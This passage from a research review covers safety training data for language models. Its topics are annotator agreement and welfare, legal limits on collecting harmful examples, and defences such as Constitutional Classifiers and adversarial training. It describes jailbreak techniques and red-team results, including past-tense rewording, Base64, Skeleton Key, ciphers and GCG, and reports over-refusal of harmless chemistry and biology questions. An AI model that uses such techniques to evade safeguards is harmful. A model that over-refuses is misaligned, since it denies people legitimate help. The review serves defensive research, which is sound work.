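In the Anthropic project, three reviewers each rated a sample of 1,000 attacks. Ganguli and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. With the attacker's own rating included, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure.

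For Egida, five of the researchers labelled 1,000 answers from ten language models, with three people marking each answer "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". The three people agreed 75.5% of the time. Leaving out the uncertain cases, individual raters agreed with the judge model, Llama Guard 3, 77.7% of the time on average, with a range of 74 to 81%. This agreement was strong on weapons and cybercrime and weaker on misinformation. Some cases were unclear because the request itself, such as a question about why guns should be banned entirely, might not be harmful.

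A simple model shows what this disagreement costs. Suppose each person independently gives the right label with probability $q$. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Agreement of 82% then means that each label is right about 90% of the time, and agreement of 61% means about 73%. Now write "safe" as $+1$ and "unsafe" as $-1$. On average, a noisy label equals the true one multiplied by $2q-1$. The signal shrinks while the random variation stays about the same size, so averaging out the noise takes more examples, by a factor of

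$$\frac{1}{(2q-1)^2} = \frac{1}{2A-1}$$

An estimated 1.6 BeaverTails safety labels carry as much information as one perfect label. For the dataset's harmlessness comparisons, the figure is about 4.6, so 10,000 of them carry about as much information as 2,200 perfect ones.

Asking more people to label each answer also helps. If each person is right 90% of the time, the majority of three is right about 97% of the time. At the prices in the table, three labels on a new request provide about 20% more information per dollar than one, because writing the request is the expensive part. But when extra versions of a request are almost free, labelling each version once provides about twice as much information per dollar as labelling it three times.

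None of this fixes a mistake that the labellers share. During the first two weeks of BeaverTails, many workers understood harmlessness differently from the researchers. Ten times as many of these labels would have taught a model the workers' understanding more precisely, and only better instructions could have brought the model closer to the researchers' policy.

Replacing people with models saves money but doesn't remove disagreement over labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models as labellers on BeaverTails and found that each pair disagreed on 10 to 20% of the samples, even when both models came from the same family. The disagreement rate among the human BeaverTails workers was similar, at 18%.

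### The cost to the people who do the work

The Sama workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence so that OpenAI could build a classifier to detect such content. Perrigo found that they took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The most junior workers earned roughly 5 to 9 cents per passage, based on the workers' own count of how many they labelled.

All four workers he interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. They said counselling was rare and unhelpful, while Sama said therapists were available at any time. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. Most of the roughly three dozen workers moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs.

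Anthropic's reviewers reported much less distress. In 49 responses from 15 people, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and several people said they enjoyed the task. The reviewers earned at least $20 an hour, could skip a conversation after seeing a preview, and had a chat channel with the researchers, which probably helped. However, the survey was optional, so the unhappiest reviewers may not have answered it. The material may also have been milder than the text sent to Sama.

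More recent accounts suggest the problem persists. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who labelled pornography for an AI data company for eight hours a day, then worked a second job posing as a sex chatbot. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Asia is now an officer of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care and against strict non-disclosure agreements. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from the Communications Workers of America, also lists a lack of mental health protection among US data workers' complaints.

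In January 2025, contractors sued Scale AI and two related firms in federal court in California, as Morgante (2025) reported in *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit*. The contractors alleged that the firms had not properly disclosed how disturbing the work would be. According to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, the six plaintiffs described material about suicide, sexual predation and child abuse.

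Scale AI has since agreed to pay $12.5 million in a separate case about wages and employment status, without admitting liability. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale in California up to February 2026, and a California court has given it preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an account by the law firm King & Siegel. Cheap labelling can therefore become more expensive later, but the settlement doesn't establish whether the work caused psychological harm. In the related field of content moderation, Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025) reports that TikTok settled a moderator's claim of psychological harm in August 2025 on unspecified terms.

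A method that needs fewer examples exposes fewer people to harmful material. At the pace Sama's workers described, one person could read 2,000 passages in 8 to 13 shifts but would need more than 1,300 shifts to read 334,000.

### Harms that allow few examples or none

For some harms, the price of an example matters less than whether it is legal to collect. In early 2022, OpenAI paid Sama $787.50 for 1,400 sexual and violent images, or 56 cents each, in a separate pilot project. A billing document that Perrigo reviewed put some of the images in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama stopped the project and said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never intended to collect such images and had not opened them.

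Section 2252A of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse imagery. One defence applies to people who have fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to law enforcement, but it doesn't protect someone assembling a training set. The law covers visual material, including some computer-generated images, so it restricts training data for image models more directly than it restricts written requests to a chatbot.

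Text can be illegal to possess as well. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Academic research can count as a reasonable excuse, but a company would have to be sure its own work qualified.

When developers can't collect examples of a harm, they have to rely on training against other harms to cover it. Refusal of plain requests often carries over to new topics, as it did for Hashemzadeh and colleagues' router, but resistance to jailbreaks may not carry over as well.

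Weapons pose a different problem because few people can judge the answers. Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether their crowdworkers had the expertise to evaluate instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine. Someone without training in chemistry can mistake a confident but useless answer for a dangerous one, or overlook the one detail an attacker needs in a vague answer. The team suggested bringing in outside organisations that specialise in such subjects.

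An accurate collection of dangerous answers would also help an attacker who stole it. *Safe RLHF* warns that someone could use even its published attack prompts to train a model towards harm. Preference optimisation usually requires a developer to keep more dangerous material than fine-tuning on refusals alone, because the rejected answers are harmful.

When few specialists are available, their time limits how many examples can be checked. At ten minutes each, 2,000 answers would take 333 hours to check, which a small team could manage in a few weeks. At the same rate, a set the size of WildJailbreak, with 262,000 examples, would take one specialist about 22 years of full-time work.

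## Can generated data stand in for collected attacks?

A language model can write attacks much faster than people can collect them, and the attacks need almost no labelling when the model starts from requests already known to be harmful. Developers can wait for a real attack and have a model imitate it, or they can write down what is forbidden and have a model invent both the requests and ways to disguise them.

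### One attack and a thousand imitations

Peng and colleagues tested imitation on six attack strategies to see how well a developer could block a strategy after catching only a few examples of it. Each strategy had one form that the defenders observed and an altered form that they did not.

| Strategy | Observed form | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request until it works | The same, with translated or misspelled words |
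| ReNeLLM | A request inside a table or a Python script | A request inside an unfinished paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | An instruction to add a warning instead of refusing | The same, plus an instruction to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot | A long series of example harmful answers | A longer series |
| Crescendo | A conversation that escalates gradually | The same, with encoded messages |
| Cipher | Two simple encodings | Morse code |

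The training set and the two test sets each used a different 100 harmful requests, so a guard couldn't pass by remembering the requests.

The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B an observed jailbreak and asked it to summarise the strategy, then write a similar prompt for a different harmful request. They wrote the beginning of its reply so that it would not refuse. They repeated this until they had 1,000 variants per strategy, a step they call jailbreak proliferation.

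They then compared five defences that used these variants and harmless queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The first fine-tuned a guard classifier, Llama Guard 2, on the prompts. The second had a language model write text-matching patterns to filter out attacks. The third trained a simple classifier on embeddings of the prompts, the fourth showed the guard the five most similar known attacks, and the fifth added a protective instruction to the user's prompt. The results are averages over three protected models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

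Fine-tuning the guard worked best. After the defenders had observed one jailbreak per strategy, it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 99.6% on the observed forms and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. This left 16 times as much of the original ASR on the variants (6.4%) as on the observed forms (0.4%). Text-matching patterns reduced the ASR more than 15-fold on the observed forms but lost much more of their effect on the variants, presumably because they depend on exact wording.

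The generated variants accounted for most of the guard's success. With one observed jailbreak per strategy and no variants, the fine-tuned guard's average ASR over both test sets was 12%. With 1,000 variants per strategy, it was about 1.3%. When the team used fewer variants, it repeated them to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from having more distinct examples, not from longer training. Using a stronger model to write the variants also helped. The fine-tuned guard's ASR was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, though it did not fall steadily between them. The other defences gained little from a stronger model.

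Peng and colleagues set the guard's threshold to keep its original refusal rate, and over-refusal on WildChat queries rose only slightly. This is a fairly easy test because the guard had trained on harmless queries from the same collection, which they think partly explains the result.

The unseen attacks are all close variants of observed ones. The team never left one of the six strategies out of training to test the defence on it, so the 93.6% measures how well protection carries over to new attacks within a strategy the defenders have already discovered.

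### Starting from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a method that can start without any observed attacks. The researchers, at Anthropic, wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Their list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of school chemistry. It also permits phishing and counterfeiting, even though they are harmful, because this guard was meant to catch only chemical weapons content and the team didn't want it to flag everything suspicious.

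A language model that was not trained to refuse then writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The team expands the set of examples with transformations that keep the meaning: translation, paraphrase, different background instructions, the styles of known jailbreaks, and combinations of these. For the first version, the team also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it write new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several turns. The training set also includes harmless queries from contractors.

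The examples train two guards. An input classifier reads the prompt, while an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway. To make this possible, the output classifier learns to predict after every token whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Training lowers

$$\lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(y, p_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not, and $p_t$ is the classifier's estimate of $y$ after $t$ tokens. The penalty $\ell$ grows as $p_t$ moves away from $y$. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the classifier good at predicting text. A single labelled answer of 500 tokens provides 500 training predictions, but they overlap so much that they provide far less information than 500 separate answers would.

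Sharma and colleagues varied the size of the classifier, the amount of training data and the number of transformations. With the false-alarm rate held constant, the share of attacks that the classifier caught generally rose with all three. Larger input classifiers also had a smaller generalisation gap, meaning that this share fell less on attacks built from unfamiliar techniques. The transformations experiment used only a quarter of the data, which suggests that variety helps even in a smaller dataset. In the Egida experiments, adding attack styles made no significant difference, but the researchers trained the model itself on at most a few thousand pairs.

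The paper plots the amount of data in relative terms, so it doesn't give a target number of examples. The benefit of more data also depends on the type of model being trained. In later work at Anthropic, a linear probe, which has far fewer parameters than a language model, did no better when trained on more than about a quarter of the available conversations.

Generated data can also make a guard worse. Attacks written from descriptions of known techniques had improved the first version, but the team left them out of the next one. Some supposedly harmless prompts were too close to the forbidden categories, so their labels hurt the classifier's training. The researchers recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a model without safeguards.

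The half of the constitution that describes permitted content helped catch attacks as well as avoid over-refusal. Including harmless examples generated from it improved robustness by over 40%, compared with using only a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. A guard that confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to keep false alarms down, which lets more attacks through. If the guard can tell the two apart, the developer can lower the threshold.

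Sharma and colleagues had also tried collecting successful attacks and fine-tuning the model to resist them. In preliminary experiments, the protection didn't reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code. When they moved to classifiers, they changed both the data and the kind of defence, so this isn't a clean comparison of generated with collected attacks.

### What the 95% block rate covers

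For an automated test, the team disguised ten questions about chemical weapons using combinations of techniques, some from published research and others from the company's own testers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked over 95% of the attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

Sharma and colleagues call these attempts "held-out", but only 5,681 of them used techniques and transformations that the team had kept out of the training augmentation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, reports the 95% and the 14% for a larger set of 10,000 generated prompts. Neither account gives a separate block rate for the 5,681.

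If all 5,681 attempts belong to the 10,000, the system blocked at least 92% of them. The overall success rate was 4.4%, or about 440 successful attacks. Even if all of these came from the 5,681, the success rate there would be 7.7%, so unfamiliar techniques can't have made the defence collapse on this test.

The test somewhat favours the classifiers, though, as fixed tests of detectors often do. The researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms, so they tuned the system partly on the data they used to test it. They also used the same library of transformations for training and evaluation, except for the techniques they held out.

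The output classifiers even did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. The new techniques changed the prompts, but the output classifiers read only the answers, which were not necessarily new. The unusual prompts also tended to make the protected model write worse answers, which look more suspicious. An attack can therefore be out-of-distribution for a classifier that reads prompts but not for one that reads answers.

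### What happened when people attacked the classifiers

Before the automated test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and an estimated 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. The company estimates from usage logs that they spent about 4,700 hours, and it paid out about $95,000.

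None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most successful attackers mostly exploited the grading. Some rephrased the questions until they were nearly harmless, and others scored points by getting very long answers.

These attacks were adaptive, which makes them much better evidence than a fixed set of prompts. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for a usable product. The version in the automated test raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the people in this programme never attacked it. The researchers also applied the improved method to the prototype's subject and replayed a sample of the old attacks. The new guard did better than the prototype, but the attackers had tuned those prompts against the prototype.

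In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a chemical-weapons version of its classifiers for a week, without changing them during that time. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the first of eight questions and four got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The company paid the four $55,000 in total. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

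The attackers' methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones, all well known by then. The training data contained jailbreak styles, and the input classifier was trained specifically against coded communication. So a classifier can train on many generated examples of a familiar technique and still miss a version that a patient person finds by trial and error.

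### Later versions and later attacks

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking material and have the model put it back together. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. The input classifier checked only the prompt and the output classifier checked only the answer, so neither assessed the two together.

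The researchers replaced the two guards with one "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. They used their standard input classifier, with no special training for the new role. The fix was to give the guard more of the conversation. More generated examples might not have helped, since an answer about "food flavourings" contains little evidence of harm for a classifier without the context that shows what the phrase stands for.

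To compare systems, the team counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Two further designs reduced compute by running a lightweight screen on every conversation and passing only suspicious ones to a better classifier.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused |
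|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The counts are small enough for chance to matter. If the exchange classifier had been no more robust than its predecessor, it would still have done at least this much better about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, a difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Both calculations treat the discoveries as independent. The comparison is also imperfect because the protected models differed, and the team changed some of the questions and the rewards between campaigns.

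The final system screens conversations with a probe, which takes little compute, and sends about 5.5% of them to the second stage. It adds roughly 1% to a large model's compute, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

Failing to find a universal jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. Participants in the bounty programme also found no jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it shows how much such a result depends on who is looking.

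Automated attacks have since improved. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) describes several cases involving the UK's AI Security Institute. In February 2026, the institute developed an automated method that refines an attack using only the defended system's responses. In April, it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also jailbroke Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended the attack to longer tasks within days. These models differ from the one the final system protected, and their safeguards may too, so the results don't directly contradict the January figures. But they make the 1,700 hours of mostly manual attacks less reassuring than they seemed at the time.

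### Generated attacks cover what the generator can think of

Suppose that a share $c$ of real attacks resembles something in the generated data. The overall success rate is then

$$\text{ASR} = c\,a_{\text{in}} + (1-c)\,a_{\text{out}}$$

where $a_{\text{in}}$ is the success rate of attacks that resemble the data and $a_{\text{out}}$ is that of the others. If $c$ is 90%, $a_{\text{in}}$ is 2% and $a_{\text{out}}$ is 40%, the overall rate is 5.8%. Generating more of the same might halve $a_{\text{in}}$, which would lower the total only to 4.9%. Raising the coverage to 95% would lower it to 3.9%. In practice $c$ isn't fixed either, because attackers abandon techniques that fail and share the ones that work.

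One way to improve coverage is to separate an attack's form from its content. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor has been updating this way since April 2026. When a new jailbreak style appears, staff collect at least 30 examples. A language model turns them into rewriting rules, such as using the vocabulary and sentence structure of classical Chinese. The system then applies these rules to stored requests from ten harm categories. Even if all the collected examples concern fraud, the guard gets training data in the new style for the other nine categories.

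The system rewrites harmless requests in the same way, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat classical Chinese as dangerous. For the same reason, when the threat is a new topic, such as help with gambling, all the harmless examples are about that topic. One might be a request for advice on how to stop gambling.

GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1, which come from different developers, write the conversations. Using three models makes the data more varied and gets around refusals by any one of them. A single model refuses some of the writing tasks because of its safety training, which can leave gaps in the data on the most sensitive subjects. Anthropic dealt with the same problem by using a model without refusal training, but most outside developers don't have one.

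Each update starts with about 4,000 generated samples. The system checks their labels and selects examples based on the current guard's mistakes. For instance, if the guard tends to block harmless requests about a new subject, the selection corrects for that. Adapting to a new threat takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without a person taking over.

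Sangfor's guard needed updates for 15 threats in two months, though it had already been trained on many attacks. Some of the threats were new topics, and others were familiar harms in new disguises. The updates were impressively fast, but the need for so many suggests that the guard's earlier training covered little.

Gaps in harmless data cause a different problem, which is false alarms on harmless questions. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level test. At a fixed level of robustness, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors. The researchers therefore attribute the errors to the small classifier's limited ability in chemistry, although more advanced harmless examples might also help.

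Deployed models have continued to over-block specialists. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked by the model's safeguards by about 85% to limit false alarms. Anthropic continued to block requests in areas such as virology and toxicology.

### Somebody has to notice the first attack

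A developer needs at least one example of an attack to generate imitations of it. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can identify a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if it could not do so while the model was answering. But if an attacker keeps a jailbreak private and uses it sparingly, the developer may never find an example.

Anthropic began using both of its methods with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists several ways of finding attacks. Slower, more accurate classifiers review conversations afterwards, outside researchers can earn rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks, and contractors watch public forums and black markets. Once Anthropic has an attack, it can generate variants and retrain the guard. The report says that adjustments of this general kind often take one to ten days, while more fundamental weaknesses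 can take weeks or months to fix.

Sangfor also searches its traffic automatically for harmful topics that the guard hasn't met. The system converts each conversation $x$ into an embedding $\phi(x)$ and measures how far it is from its ten nearest neighbours $x_1, \ldots, x_{10}$ in the training data:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \left(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x_i))\right)$$

The system computes the same score for every training example against the rest of the training data, and flags conversations that score higher than 99% of those examples. It then groups the flagged conversations by similarity. Once a group has at least 30 members, staff look at it and decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless trend or noise.

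This can reveal a topic nobody had thought to include in the rules, but only after 30 similar conversations. The company's staff instead gather new jailbreak styles from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection unreliable for styles that vary so much.

In June 2026, a warning about Claude Fable 5 came from outside Anthropic. According to CNAS, researchers at Amazon and other companies had apparently jailbroken the model and extracted information useful for cyberattacks. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that nobody testing the model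 had found a universal jailbreak.

Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 was available again by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique "in over 99% of cases". The patched model therefore returned less than three weeks after the shutdown. Like the 99.6% from Peng and colleagues, this figure is for a technique the defenders already knew about, and it doesn't show how the model would handle a different one.

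### When one success is enough

Training the guard on imitations of an attack can't undo harm the attack has already done, so responding after the first attack makes sense only if that attack does limited damage. Peng and colleagues point out that the approach suits cases where an attacker needs long access to a jailbroken model, but may be inadequate where one harmful answer can directly cause serious harm.

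Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a weapons project to estimate how much their classifiers would help. The project has $N$ steps, and all of them must succeed. With full help from an unguarded model, a non-expert completes each step with a probability of 95%. With the classifiers in place, the attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one 40% of the time. These figures come from the best performance in the bounty programme. A partial answer gives a 50% chance of completing the step, so the average chance per step is

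$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

For a project with 50 steps, the chance of success is $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7%, without the classifiers and $0.77^{50}$, or about 0.0002%, with them, a reduction by a factor of roughly 37,000. The paper simulates individual attackers and gives a median reduction by a factor of about 100,000. For a harm that takes only one step, the same assumptions give 95% without the classifiers and 77% with them, so the classifiers provide hardly any protection.

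Anthropic bases its plans on the expectation that an attacker without expertise will need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which leaves time to notice and respond. Its safeguards report acknowledges that protection is weaker against threats where a little guidance is enough. The company considers those threats less likely but is uncertain about this.

The 50-step calculation also assumes that each step is a separate obstacle, which isn't true for someone with a universal jailbreak. They can get detailed help with every step, so the chance of success goes back towards 7.7% until the developer discovers the jailbreak and blocks it.

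## Does training against one attack protect against another?

Safety training that blocks one jailbreak may not stop the next. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered an explanation that later papers still use, which they called mismatched generalisation. A model first learns from an enormous and varied collection of text, then gets its safety training from a much narrower one, so it can have abilities that its safety training never covered.

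Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models had learned enough Base64 to follow instructions written in it. Their safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form, and the models answered such requests. Wei and colleagues also described competing objectives, where a prompt makes a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse, for example by demanding a reply that begins with "Sure".

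Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts tested, against models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks worked on all 32 prompts from the developers' own safety testing. The researchers couldn't inspect the companies' training data, so mismatched generalisation remained a hypothesis. They also argued that larger models could make the problem worse, since each new ability gives an attacker another way to phrase a request.

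### A change of tense

Base64 looks nothing like an ordinary request, so it isn't very surprising that refusal didn't extend to it. Changing the tense alters a request much less. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each as a question about how people did such things in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them drew a harmful answer. The table gives the ASR with GPT-4 as the judge.

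| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Allowing 20 attempts explains only part of the increase, because a single past-tense question succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-4o. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's rate was 65%.

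R2D2 is the most relevant model here because its developers used adversarial training against GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an automated attack that appends seemingly random text to a request. R2D2's past-tense rate was 56% according to the second judge, well below 98% but still high. There is no result for the same model without adversarial training, so the training may have helped a little.

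GPT-4o also resisted a known attack much better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo but did no better against a new one. GCG strings developed on a different model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of those to GPT-4o. For past-tense questions, the success rates under the same judge were 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o.

Fine-tuning easily closed this particular gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They varied the number of ordinary conversation examples mixed in with the refusals from about 900 to about 19,000.

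| Refusals as a share of the training data | ASR, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to protect the model on requests it had never seen, as long as the training included the form the attack used. But the training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The ordinary conversations in the training data came from a general dataset. Harmless questions about the past on similar topics might have kept over-refusal lower, as the matched harmless prompts did in LIS.

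### What later models show

Developers have known about the past-tense attack since 2024, but it kept working on some models. OpenAI (2025) tested its own and Anthropic's models on 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, with some external safeguards relaxed. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were generally robust but were most vulnerable to the past-tense attack. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, but it often worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

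Some of the answers counted as successful attacks would not help an attacker. One test question asked which tactics had been most effective for promoting racism in the past. Opus 4 listed segregation laws, propaganda and similar measures, and OpenAI counted the answer as a failure, though a history textbook might contain the same list. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar problem with o1-preview, whose answers were often too general to be much use. Rewording a request can change its meaning, so the published success rates probably overstate the danger.

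*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus in English and Hausa, a West African language. Its 60 requests concerned harms in a Nigerian setting, such as local fraud schemes and tampering with electricity meters. The models answered safely 40.0% of the time in the present tense, 15.6% in the past tense and 57.2% in the future tense. Because they complied with most of the present-tense requests, they evidently didn't treat many of these subjects as off limits. The difference between tenses is therefore more informative than the rates themselves. The future tense made these models more cautious, whereas it had made models less safe in the 2024 tests.

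Newer models resist many old attacks. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the attacks generally succeeded less often with each newer release. On the cipher test in *aiXamine* (2026), GPT-4o scored 65 out of 100 for robustness, while GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 all scored above 96. Those three newer models scored lower against PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting the request. GPT-5 scored 75, Grok 4.1 scored 38 and Gemini 3 scored 20. Claude 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B scored 96 or more on both tests, so a large gap isn't inevitable.

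Some improvements look like patches for particular forms of attack. *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (Hajizadeh, 2026) found that two small GPT-5 models refused all 50 requests framed as past events, a framing that had worked on GPT-4o 58% of the time. After one further change of form, about half the requests succeeded, though this second test used material from GPT-4o, which may have inflated the result. Improvements can also be limited to one topic. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counted universal jailbreaks, which it defined as prompts that succeed over 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its expert-guided search found ten for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had similar or higher numbers in the other four areas. The same search found no universal jailbreaks in any area for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

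### Adversarial training in rounds

Tests of commercial models can't isolate the effect of training against one attack, since outsiders don't know what else the training included. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did the training themselves for *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5.

Most of their experiments turned the models into classifiers. The six tasks included recognising spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and choosing the less harmful of two replies. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer into a wrong one, so no separate judge was needed to decide whether it had worked. But most of these tasks are unrelated to harmful requests, so the results are better evidence about how robustness spreads from one attack to another than about refusal.

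Howe and colleagues' main attack was GCG, which they used to add ten tokens to the end of the text. GCG starts with arbitrary tokens and shortlists substitutions using the model's gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to small changes in the input. It tries the shortlisted substitutions, keeps the best and repeats. They ran a separate search for each piece of text, which makes the attack stronger than using a single string meant to work on every text.

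Each round of adversarial training began with 200 new attacks against the current version of the model, which were added to a pool. The model then trained on 1,000 examples, with as many attacked ones as the pool could supply, up to 800, and clean ones for the rest. The number of attacked examples therefore rose from 200 in the first round to 800 from the fourth round on. Once the pool was large enough to choose from, the sampling favoured recent attacks and ones that the model still got wrong. The attacks also became stronger during training, from 8 search steps to 64.

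After five rounds, the attack success rate had fallen from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. By then the team had generated only 1,000 different attacked examples, although each model had also trained on 20,000 clean examples for its task. The test attack ran for 128 steps, twice as many as any attack in training. Further rounds reduced the success rate to below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on clean text usually held steady or improved.

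Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. This was partly because some of them started out more robust, an advantage they kept during training but didn't extend. Larger models didn't always start out more robust, however. Before adversarial training, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool on spam than one with 124 million.

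Larger models also needed more computing in total. The usual estimate for the cost of training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. The largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each training token costs about 1,500 times as much, and so does each step of the search for attacks. To be cheaper overall, the large model would have to reach the same robustness with less than a 1,500th of the examples. If people have to collect the attacks, the saving in examples may still be worth it. When a computer generates them, as here, the smaller model is cheaper to harden.

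### Changing the attack or moving it

Howe and colleagues then tested the trained models on attacks that differed from the training attacks in method or position.

| Trained against | Tested against | Did protection carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end | GCG with a longer search | Yes, at every size |
| GCG at the end | BEAST, a weaker attack, at the end | Yes, at every size |
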